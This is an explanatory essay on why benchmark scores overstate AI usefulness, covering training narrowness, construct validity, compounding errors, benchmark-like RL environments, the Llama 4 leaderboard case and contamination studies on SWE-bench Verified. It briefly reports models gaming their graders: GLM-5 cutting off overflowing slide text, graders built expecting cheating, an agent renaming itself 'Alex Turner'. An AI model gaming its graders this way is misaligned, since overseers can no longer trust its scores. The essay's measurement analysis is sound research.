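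Some work is also very hard to turn into a training environment. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel mentioned building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Broad coverage can't replace transfer for this kind of work, so the model would have to bring the skill from elsewhere, and Patel doubted that it would. He cited a remark by Amodei that models may get worse when they handle longer contexts than they were trained on. This is weak evidence, as Patel partly conceded, because a long context is not the same as a long project.

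Toner's guess falls between the two positions. She expected automatic grading to spread to some new domains, though these would cover only a small share of what people want from AI. She thought training there would make models learn so quickly that each further domain would need only a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples. She didn't know whether a domain would be as broad as "manage an online business" or as narrow as "book a flight," and if domains are that narrow, her position is close to hand-feeding.

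### What each version predicts

Both the strong and the weak version predict that models will get better at common office work as developers add environments for it, so we can't use that improvement to decide which version is right. Unusual work would be a better test. For example, researchers could take a nurse-scheduling program that only one hospital uses and compare two otherwise similar models on it, one trained on a hundred kinds of environment and the other on a thousand, with no scheduling in either set.

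If variety produces general skill, the second model should do much better at the hospital. Models' skills should also become more even as training broadens. Each new kind of environment should add less than the one before, because the model will already be fairly good at it. On Toner's view, both models might do badly at first, but the second should need far fewer examples to learn the program.

If the gains come from broad coverage rather than general skill, the two models should do about equally badly at using scheduling software until someone builds an environment for it. Ability in each domain should rise soon after developers start training on it and hardly at all before then. Progress should slow everywhere if developers stop adding environments.

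Outsiders would have trouble running this test because, as Epoch AI notes, they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. A developer could run it by leaving one whole domain out of the training mix and checking whether the model improves there anyway.

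## The case that the gap comes from what benchmarks measure

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we learn remarkably little from this about GPT-4's ability to practice law. A lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day, as Narayanan put it in a set of slides. The essay argues that the exam overemphasizes subject knowledge and underemphasizes practical skills that are far harder to test in a standardized format.

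GPT-4 came out in 2023, before developers relied heavily on RLVR, so practice in test-like environments probably doesn't explain this gap, although old exam questions in the pretraining data may have raised the score. The third view in the dispute generalizes from cases like this one to argue that a high score can overstate a model's usefulness even if training hasn't narrowed its skills, because the tasks that make good test questions differ from the tasks people do at work.

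### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists needed the concept because they can't observe a personality trait directly and have to ask whether questionnaire answers are really a sign of it. "Mathematical reasoning" raises the same problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care about whether a model can file their taxes or price their insurance rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

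For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, even though an argument that the tasks were realistic could count. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

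Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. This would be true even if no developer had ever trained on anything like AIME.

A benchmark can be valid even if its makers offer no evidence that it is. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so its percentages are a better guide to the habits of academic researchers than to the benchmarks in a current model announcement.

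Some benchmarks may measure something other than what they are meant to. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure bias, but its ranking of the models was closer to the reasoning benchmarks' rankings than to those of the other bias benchmarks. A model that scores better on it may just be better at reasoning.

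A test score also depends on the mix of questions, so it can change even when the AI's ability doesn't. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, recalled that AI had narrowly missed a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It could solve geometry problems by brute force, in as little as 19 seconds, but it struggled with combinatorics, which made up two of that year's six problems. Sanderson said it would have won gold if there had been more geometry.

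### How gradable tasks crowd out the rest

Benchmark designers have good reasons for rejecting tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) sets out standards based on work on Terminal-Bench. A program must be able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, which rules out requests like "make this game more fun." The description must be complete enough that if two experts each wrote a test from it, both tests would accept the same solutions. The task can't depend on live external services, because it has to behave the same way every time.

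Bercovich also requires tasks to be realistic, in that somebody must get paid to do them, and most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks came from contributors' own jobs. But a set of realistic tasks can still be unrepresentative. If we picked only the parts of a doctor's week that a program can grade, we would get real dosage calculations but no conversations with worried relatives.

Benchmarks leave out tacit standards in much the same way. Reviewers often object that a task is underspecified, and the task's author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field. In that case, Bercovich wants the author to cite an authoritative source. That rule is fair for a test, but much of what new employees learn, such as whose approval they need or how polished a draft should be, isn't written down anywhere.

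*Benchmark Factory* (2026) illustrates why designers are so strict. Three engineers checked 58 automatic verdicts on tasks built from real code changes and judged five of the verdicts wrong. In all five, the grader had failed the model for missing details that the task description never mentioned, such as the priority of an item. The proposed remedy is to remove or rewrite such tasks. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes a chance to find out whether the model would ask for the missing details, as an employee given the same vague request could.

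Even benchmarks built around jobs involve these compromises. *JobBench* (2026) starts from occupations whose workers would like to automate some of their duties. Its makers run different agents on each task several times and keep the task only if the attempts, taken together, satisfy more than 90% of the grading criteria. This removes broken tasks, but also sound ones with a large part that no current agent can do. *SQBench* (2026) describes its 220 workplace tasks as abstractions of work patterns, not a statistically representative sample.

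Because of how the tasks were selected, the score is weak evidence of how well models do on the excluded ones. Models may do worse on them, but a model might also be better with worried relatives than with dosages.

### Small error rates in long jobs

The arithmetic for jobs that include unfamiliar tasks also applies to errors. Suppose a job has 20 steps that all have to go right, and a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of finishing the job is again 0.95^20, or about 36%. The same model scores 95% on a benchmark of single steps. This gap appears even though the score is accurate, the model hasn't overfit, and it is as good at step 20 as at step 1. To finish 90% of these jobs, it would have to succeed at about 99.5% of steps.

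In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a similar rule roughly fits METR's data on research-engineering tasks. Ord assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

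On this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger difference, a factor of four to six. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, but buyers who need 99% success would still be limited to tasks much shorter than the headline figure for 50% success.

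Models can also notice their mistakes. If the model in the 20-step example caught and fixed half of its errors, it would finish 60% of the jobs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI annotator to study 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover.

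*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the formula for independent steps with actual results. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula gives 33% for tasks four times as long. The model's actual rate was 22%, perhaps because it tended to continue with a wrong approach once it had started on one. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula gives about 34% for a model starting at that average. The 36% figure therefore illustrates how errors can add up but doesn't predict how any particular model will perform. Benchmarks can also use long tasks, and the closer those are to the length of a real job, the less of the gap compounding can explain.

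Average scores also don't show how much failures cost. Suppose a correct refund saves a company $5 in staff time and a wrong one costs it $400. A model that gets 98% of refunds right would lose the company an average of about $3 per refund. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in simulated customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

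### Waiting for firms to reorganize

Even a reliable model would take time to affect the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, and a review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates the three stages with legal work. Developing a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and convincing law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. A benchmark score can jump as soon as a new model exists, long before any law firm has changed how it works.

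The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists some of the many tasks the firms face: giving the tool the right data and permissions, finding evaluations that suit its users, training those users and redesigning workflows. An organization that treats each deployment as a one-off has to repeat much of this work every time. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster.

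In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel dismissed this explanation as "cope" for abilities that models lack. He argued that companies hire people all the time, and that a model with human-like abilities would be easier to bring in than a person. It could read a company's entire message archive in minutes, and an employer could avoid the risk of a bad hire by adding another copy of a proven model.

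This argument works well for a model that learns like a person. A less capable model needs specially prepared data and redesigned workflows because it can't work these things out for itself, so slow adoption is partly a result of missing ability. Slow adoption also can't explain Sutskever's example of the two alternating bugs, since that user had already adopted the model. It better explains why productivity statistics lag behind benchmark scores than why a model fails at a task someone has just given it.

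### The same tasks are missing from training

Benchmarks and RL environments have the same parts, so work that is hard to turn into a test is also hard to turn into a training task, as Patel pointed out in the conversation with Sanderson.

Patel's explanation builds on his idea that tasks must be "grindable." If two attempts start from identical copies of a code repository and only one succeeds, something the model did differently must be the cause. Financial markets and new businesses change daily, so attempts start from different situations and it is much harder to tell which decision caused the result. Patel, who doesn't work at a lab, called his explanation a "totally naive theory."

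Other work takes too long to grade. Évariste Galois's early 19th-century ideas about symmetry eventually became group theory, but the academy rejected his papers. Sanderson said the mathematical community took about a hundred years to settle on the value of Galois's ideas. He doubts there will ever be a benchmark score for proposing good conjectures, and expects to learn about progress in that skill from a change in how mathematicians talk about AI.

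What can be measured isn't fixed, however. Patel observed that coding agents were getting better at writing clean code, not just code that works, and guessed that developers were using language models to judge the code's quality.

The narrowness view and the measurement view can both be true, because tests and training share these limits. A model rarely practices asking a colleague what a vague request meant, and a benchmark rarely checks whether it would ask. If the model turns out to be bad at this, lack of practice can explain the weakness, as the narrowness view holds, even though the benchmark score could never have revealed it, as the measurement view holds.

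### An observation that would separate the two views

Suppose two models do equally well on held-out tests, but only one of them has trained on test-like tasks. Researchers could give both the same ordinary work and have the people who need it judge the results. If the gap comes only from what benchmarks measure, both models should fall short of their test scores by about the same amount. If test-like training makes models narrow, the model that had it should do worse.

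The result could easily be mixed. Suppose both models score 80% on the held-out tests, but at work the model without test-like training succeeds 50% of the time and the model with it 40%. The 30 points that both lose would then come mostly from differences between tests and work, and the second model's extra 10 from narrowness. Studies of real work can measure the total gap, but they can't divide it like this unless developers reveal what each model trained on.

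The choice of held-out test also matters. If its format is so unfamiliar that test-like practice doesn't help, two models with equal scores may be equally capable, and on either view they should do equally well at work. The narrowness would show up only in the public benchmarks, where the model that had practiced would score higher without being more useful.

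## Do developers build training environments from public benchmarks?

Some developers publish part of what their models train on, and their reports leave little doubt that many training tasks, at least for software, have the same form as public benchmarks. But the shared format doesn't establish that developers chose it for the reason Sutskever suggested, to make the model look good at release. A developer could use the same format because customers want bugs fixed and running tests is an easy way to check a fix.

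### What open-weight developers report

The most direct evidence comes from companies that release their models' weights, because they often publish detailed technical reports too. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu, describes more than 10,000 software environments built from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Each environment starts from a reported issue and the pull request that resolved it, and the verifier runs fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. SWE-bench used the same method, but its original version covered only 12 Python projects.

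For command-line tasks, Zhipu gave a coding agent technical web pages, some example tasks and the specification for Harbor, a task format that also works for Terminal-Bench 2. The agent had to write a complete task from each page and revise it until it passed Harbor's validation script. For search, Zhipu linked facts from over two million web pages into questions that take several steps to answer. It threw out any question that a model without search tools got right even once in eight attempts. The remaining questions closely resemble those in BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

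The most obvious borrowing from a benchmark is a small amount of what Zhipu calls "MRCR-like data," which it added in a stage before RL. MRCR is an OpenAI test in which a model reads a very long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and has to reproduce, say, the answer to the third one. Hardly anyone needs this at work. Zhipu said it wanted to improve recall in long dialogues, and it wrote several variants that went beyond OpenAI's version, so the training may well have taught the model something useful. Still, it's hard to see where the idea came from if not from the benchmark.

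Zhipu also built an environment for making presentation slides, which customers want but for which there was no well-known benchmark to target. The environment rewards good layout and penalizes odd blank areas. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%, and people preferred the slides to those of an earlier model 67.5% of the time. During training, the model also learned to cheat by cutting off text that was too long for the page.

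DeepSeek relied more on its own users. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company says it used no new training algorithm and credits essentially all of this stage's gains to better data and environments. Some of its coding tasks come from popular GitHub repositories. Others come from employees' and outside partners' sessions with a coding agent, and DeepSeek kept the ones that were very complex or that the model had handled badly. For office work, it built imitations of the business software that appeared in volunteers' sessions and turned failures that employees reported into new tasks.

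DeepSeek still grades the coding tasks with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass checks. So an environment can use a benchmark's grading method and take its problems from ordinary work. Training on such tasks should help with both the benchmark and ordinary work, but DeepSeek doesn't say what share of the tasks came from users.

Developers train models on far more than a few hundred benchmark problems. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 30,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tasks for agents. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer writes that the developer Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes, or isolated virtual machines, to train and evaluate its Kimi K3 model. Even so, 30,000 tasks in a single format could teach a model mostly about that format.

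Academic researchers often train models directly on benchmark datasets. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists at least six methods that use HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. Other methods in the survey train on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, or LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms. This is legitimate, since such datasets usually include a portion meant for training, and it lets researchers compare methods without building anything new. But most of the models are small, and none are sold to do office work.

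### Precautions against narrow targets

DeepSeek warns that a model that overfits to one harness may do much worse in another, so it trained its model in several. It then ran the finished model in eight harness configurations. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between harnesses. That seems fair, although the difference of almost nine points on DeepSWE is far larger than the 0.2 points by which the model beat Anthropic's Opus 5. The best DeepSWE result also came from the benchmark's official harness. Since the benchmark tasks were the same in all eight configurations, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would perform well on unfamiliar kinds of work.

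Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3. According to codepointer, different groups of tasks use different combinations of tools, prompts and memory settings. Moonshot also designed the graders on the assumption that the model will try to cheat, so a web project scores zero if it fails to build or fakes the result. Both precautions make it harder for the model to score well with one trick, but they don't affect which kinds of work the developer includes.

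Another precaution is to build private tests. Zhipu writes in *GLM-5* that "Real-world experience matters more than leaderboards," and it built an internal suite of programming tasks to measure that experience. GLM-5 was 3 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. On the internal suite, it was 1 point behind on server-side tasks and 9 points behind on chains of changes that depend on each other. If Zhipu had trained narrowly for SWE-bench, we might expect a wider gap on all the internal tasks, but the gap on server-side tasks was smaller. The internal suite also relies on unit tests and AI judges, though, so it probably leaves out much of the same work that SWE-bench does.

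DeepSeek says that near-parity with leading closed models on benchmarks does not mean parity on the hardest tasks. Its model beat Opus 5 by 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trailed it by 13 points on version 3.0 and 21 points on version 4.0. Practice on tasks like those in version 2.1 could explain part of this reversal. Model size could also explain part of it, since DeepSeek says version 4.0 requires expert scientific knowledge that a smaller model lacks.

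Benchmarks can also influence training when none of the training tasks resemble them. DeepSeek tracked DeepSWE and other public benchmarks during RL, and a team that watches a score tends to keep the changes that raise it. Microsoft AI (2026) calls its development process a "hill-climbing machine," after the method of repeatedly making changes and keeping those that improve some measure. The name fits what critics describe, but the measure doesn't have to be public. Microsoft used internal benchmarks for safety training.

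Developers often use benchmarks to judge whether training carries over to real work. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek asked whether RL on invented tasks would carry over to other tasks or real-world environments. As evidence, it reported higher scores on Tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and on two other public tests of tool use. Moonshot had also generated thousands of tools, agents and tasks for *Kimi K2* (2025) and then reported the model's score on Tau2-bench. Neither company necessarily copied that benchmark, but both used it to measure the results of their training.

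### What people in the trade say

Epoch AI's January 2026 interviews with 18 people, half of whom answered in writing, provide less direct evidence. Barber and Denain's example of a coding environment is a repository with a bug to fix, which they compare to SWE-bench Verified. One founder of an environment company had seen customers move beyond such tasks toward environments that give the model a code-hosting site, an issue tracker and an editor, as a human engineer would have.

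The interviewees expected strong growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable." This seems closer to Karpathy's later account, in which developers train on what they can check and sell, than to an attempt to copy benchmarks.

Another interviewee said that the people best at making training tasks are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used." The comment was about skill. Writing a good task requires knowing what models can't yet do and how to check the answer fairly, and benchmark makers have practiced both. But if labs hire them to write training tasks, the tasks will probably resemble benchmarks, even if nobody intends it.

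These people were few and mostly anonymous, and those who sell environments don't always know how customers use them. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers use the environments for RL versus producing worked examples for a model to imitate.

### What sellers advertise

Sellers' pages are a good guide to what they think customers want. In its undated catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, Surge AI promises "Published gains on public benchmarks." It offers software tasks "Compatible with SWE-bench out of the box," and products called Toolathlon and GDPval-Verified, which share names with public benchmarks for tool use and professional work. Some customers can train on a dataset first and pay only if it improves "the metrics that matter."

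None of this proves that anyone trains on test items. Compatibility may just mean that a customer can run the new tasks with its existing harness and grader, and the metrics that matter may be the customer's own. Surge has also published experiments on whether the gains carry over to other tests. But Surge, which presumably knows its buyers, evidently expects them to care about public scores.

SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 and BrowseComp together make up only about half a percent of the tasks in the collections that Prime Intellect offers for both testing and training. Much of the rest is openly modeled on benchmarks. For example, Prime Intellect describes one training set of about 13,800 tasks, made from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow, as "Terminal-Bench-style." According to Barber and Denain, the company has also offered bounties for new environments, including some based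 on prominent benchmarks.

Training tasks can share a benchmark's flaws as well as its format. Prime Intellect points out that tests taken from old pull requests often check incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message, so a model can fix the bug properly and still fail. The company treats these failures as noise in the training signal, but a model might also learn to guess what a project's original developers would have written. SWE-bench also takes its tests from old pull requests, so that habit would raise the model's score without making it better at software engineering.

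The most explicit statement about developers' motive comes from Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which hires experts to write training tasks. When an audience member in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* asks how Mercor prices its data, Foody replies that customers "want to be at the frontier on a given leaderboard." Mercor bases its price on what that position is worth to the customer and how many tasks it would take to get there. Some leading labs buy 50,000 tasks a month, 100 times the number in SWE-bench Verified.

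This comes close to what Sutskever described, and Foody deals with the buyers directly. However, he was talking about pricing, and in the same talk he said that labs need to cover the whole range of applications and tasks in the economy. A customer could want both, since a lab that wants to automate legal work needs some way to measure its progress, and a leaderboard for legal tasks may be the best one available.

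Mercor supplies both the leaderboard and the training tasks. Foody reported that an older Zhipu model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6% after training on 1,800 of the company's tasks, which took about $500,000 of computing power. The gain is large, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do in a law firm, because Mercor designed the training and test tasks in the same style.

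### Llama 4 and the chat leaderboard

In the best-known case of tuning a model for a leaderboard, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put it in second place, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer about the customized model, and LMArena updated its policies.

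Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the same website. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. LMArena allowed some companies to do this and publish only the best result. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average.

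Singh and colleagues also raised the share of data from the website in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not improve. We would expect this result if the model had mainly learned to please the website's visitors. LMArena disputed parts of the study.

Both cases show that a developer under pressure can tune for one public score, and that the gain may not extend far. They are weaker evidence about today's RL environments. Voters can reward a friendly tone or emojis, which don't affect a score computed by running tests. Developers also now use different benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares models on 19 benchmarks, most of them for agents and none of them a chat leaderboard. A developer might reach 90% on Terminal-Bench by training a model on thousands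 of similar tasks, but not by making it friendlier.

### What outsiders don't know about closed laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose far less about their training tasks. They occasionally share details, as when OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained o3 on part of the public training set for the ARC puzzles. Outsiders mostly have to infer closed labs' practices from public research and from what the labs buy.

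Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, make the most detailed attempt to answer this question. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) They expect labs to turn old pull requests into tasks automatically, as the makers of the public collection SWE-rebench did, and to add tasks by planting bugs in working code. They call this "likely a strong approximation" of what leading labs do. This is a guess, though a sensible one, because the methods are public and cheap. They also report that OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites, at about $20,000 each, to train its ChatGPT agent. Those purchases look more like preparation for ordinary web use than for any particular test.

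Labs also build environments themselves, so their purchases give only a partial picture. Barber and Denain were told that one reason is to keep training priorities confidential. We therefore don't know what share of a closed lab's training tasks resemble public benchmarks, or whether benchmark scores decide which environments it keeps. The open-weight developers may not be typical. They might depend more on headline scores because fewer customers have tried their models. They also have less money to spend on custom workplaces.

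### How the overlap could be innocent

SWE-rebench shows how training tasks can come to resemble a benchmark without anyone copying it. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench filtered 450,000 pull requests down to 21,336 tasks, less than 5%. It kept only changes that had a good description, came with tests, ran reliably, and had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. Anyone who wants to grade code automatically needs roughly the same things. Two teams working independently would therefore probably both choose well-described changes with good tests, even if one was building a benchmark and the other a training set.

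Training tasks for office work can also end up resembling benchmark tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations, and experienced professionals helped write its tasks. A developer that wants a model to do accounting would also hire accountants and ask them for typical assignments. Some of those assignments would closely resemble the test tasks, because both groups of accountants were describing the same job.

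So a shared format isn't good evidence of motive. Better evidence would be training on something that matters for a test but not for any job. Zhipu's MRCR-like data comes closest to this, while its slide environment is the opposite. Software repairs make up much of the known overlap, but we would expect to find them whether labs were copying benchmarks or training for jobs. If lab records showed that a lab began buying environments for a skill right after a benchmark for it became popular, without a rise in customer demand for that skill, copying would be the likelier explanation.

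Even if training environments overlap with benchmarks for innocent reasons, both can leave out the same parts of a job. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that when he asks people how much of their work involves dealing with others, most say 60% or 70%. He estimated that around 1% of evaluations measure this, and named simulated coworkers as one of the next big changes in training environments.

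## Leaked test questions and training on similar tasks: how to tell them apart

A model may score well on a public benchmark because it is good at the skill, because it has seen the questions before, or because it has practiced thousands of similar ones. Developers could help settle this by publishing how much their training data overlaps with each test. But Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most models come with no such figures, and that outsiders can't measure the overlap without the training data. Researchers therefore mostly have to infer what a model has seen from how it behaves.

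Training tasks can be more or less close to a test item. Suppose the test item is the SymPy bug from SWE-bench, in which the function kernS failed on one expression:

| Closeness to the test | Example of a training task | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | The original bug report and the developers' fix | Contamination |
| Reworded item | The same bug, with a newly written report and different variable names | Contamination |
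| New item, same format | A bug report from another Python library, with hidden tests as the grader | Teaching to the test |
| New format, same skill | A colleague's vague complaint that a billing program crashes, with an engineer judging the repair | Ordinary training |

It is hard to tell a reworded test question from a coincidental match. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, has a problem about flattening a nested list. Thousands of programmers have written code that does this, and most had never heard of MBPP. A model that learned from their code has in effect seen the question, although nobody leaked it.

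### What a search for copied text finds

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that also appears in the test. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for matching runs of 13 words, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Such filters catch copied test items but miss reworded ones, and they aren't designed to remove new items that share the test's format but none of its content.

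In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these filters miss. They used Olmo 3, whose training data is public. For each test item, they found the training texts closest in meaning and had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. Every MBPP problem had at least one such match, as did 76% of problems from the competitive programming site CodeForces. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. Together, the filters removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and less than 1% of the MBPP pairs.

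Olmo 3's RL data also contained plain copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether training on reworded test problems raises scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It rose just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any version, so the leaked problems also worked as practice in the format. At a more realistic rate of four rewritten versions of each problem per 10,000 training examples, three models gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen half compared with clean training.

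It is less clear how far the gains extend beyond the benchmark. Olmo 3's scores on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, but they were little better than guessing. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, from 55% to 67%. So, at least for simple programming, reworded test items can teach a model something that helps on other tests.

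Developers can also search for tasks with similar meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, both by matching text and by judging meaning. The check excludes the reference answers, so it could miss a training task that has different instructions but the same solution as a test item. Checking new training tasks also can't reveal what the model saw during pretraining.

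### Testing a model for memory

Researchers without access to the training data can withhold information that a model should need to solve a problem, alter the test items, or replace them with new ones. They have tried all three on SWE-bench Verified.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the name of the repository, but not the code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks.

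Much of the advantage that o3 and the other models have on SWE-bench Verified probably comes from familiarity with its twelve repositories. Liang and colleagues also tested the ten models on newer bug reports from the same repositories and on reports from seven other popular projects. Accuracy was 60–76% on SWE-bench Verified, 50–68% on the newer reports and below 53% on the other projects. Models that had memorized only the benchmark's tasks should have done much worse on the newer reports. Familiarity with the repositories is real knowledge, but it won't help with a company's private code, which is why Epoch AI questions whether benchmark scores generalize to such code.

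Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found a larger gap. Given only the bug report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file the fix changed for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for only 12% of tasks from five other Python projects. When one correct file was enough, the figures were 73% and 43%. The gap is probably wider for naming every file partly because fixes in the other projects involve more files.

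Tests that withhold information can also miss contamination. A model may recognize a bug only when it sees the code, so it may have seen the task before even if it fails to name the file. If it does name the file, we still don't know how many points memory adds to its score, because it still has to write the fix.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect on scores by disguising the code. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it, without changing what the program does or fixing the bug. For example, the class "QuerySet" in Django, a web framework, might become "LedgerSuite." The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across the four models they tested. Rewording the bug reports made almost no difference, but renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models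 tested this way by 6.0 to 7.4 points. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised version.

But renaming removes meaning as well as familiarity. The name "QuerySet" indicates what the class does, and "LedgerSuite" is misleading, so a good engineer who had never seen Django might also work more slowly with the new names. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks that were newer than the model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This only weakly supports the memory explanation, because if the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15 tasks instead of 19, and chance could hide a difference of that size.

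Testers can also alter an item so that its correct answer changes. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes a Chinese-language benchmark that subtly changes the conditions of familiar school problems. Leading models' performance fell by more than 50% on the changed versions. A model that gives the answer to the familiar version is clearly relying on memory in some sense, but it may also have treated the change as a typo, which is often correct when the question comes from a real user.

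### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix faults in the original benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It reports two separate problems, memorized solutions and faulty tests.

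The first sign of memorization was that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only," which was not clearly specified in the bug report. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different prompts. Another model judged how much each answer revealed that the questioner had not supplied. All three remembered at least some tasks:

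- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django task from a short piece of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment that one fix had deleted.
- Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and its fix when given only the task's ID.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the solutions, but they don't show how much this raised the scores. Chen and colleagues later tried to count such cases. They revealed each task's description piece by piece, and human experts checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet received. Every model did so for more than 65% of the tasks, and for more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual fix or tests. These percentages don't measure how much the scores rose either, because a model can have memorized the solution to a task it could have solved anyway.

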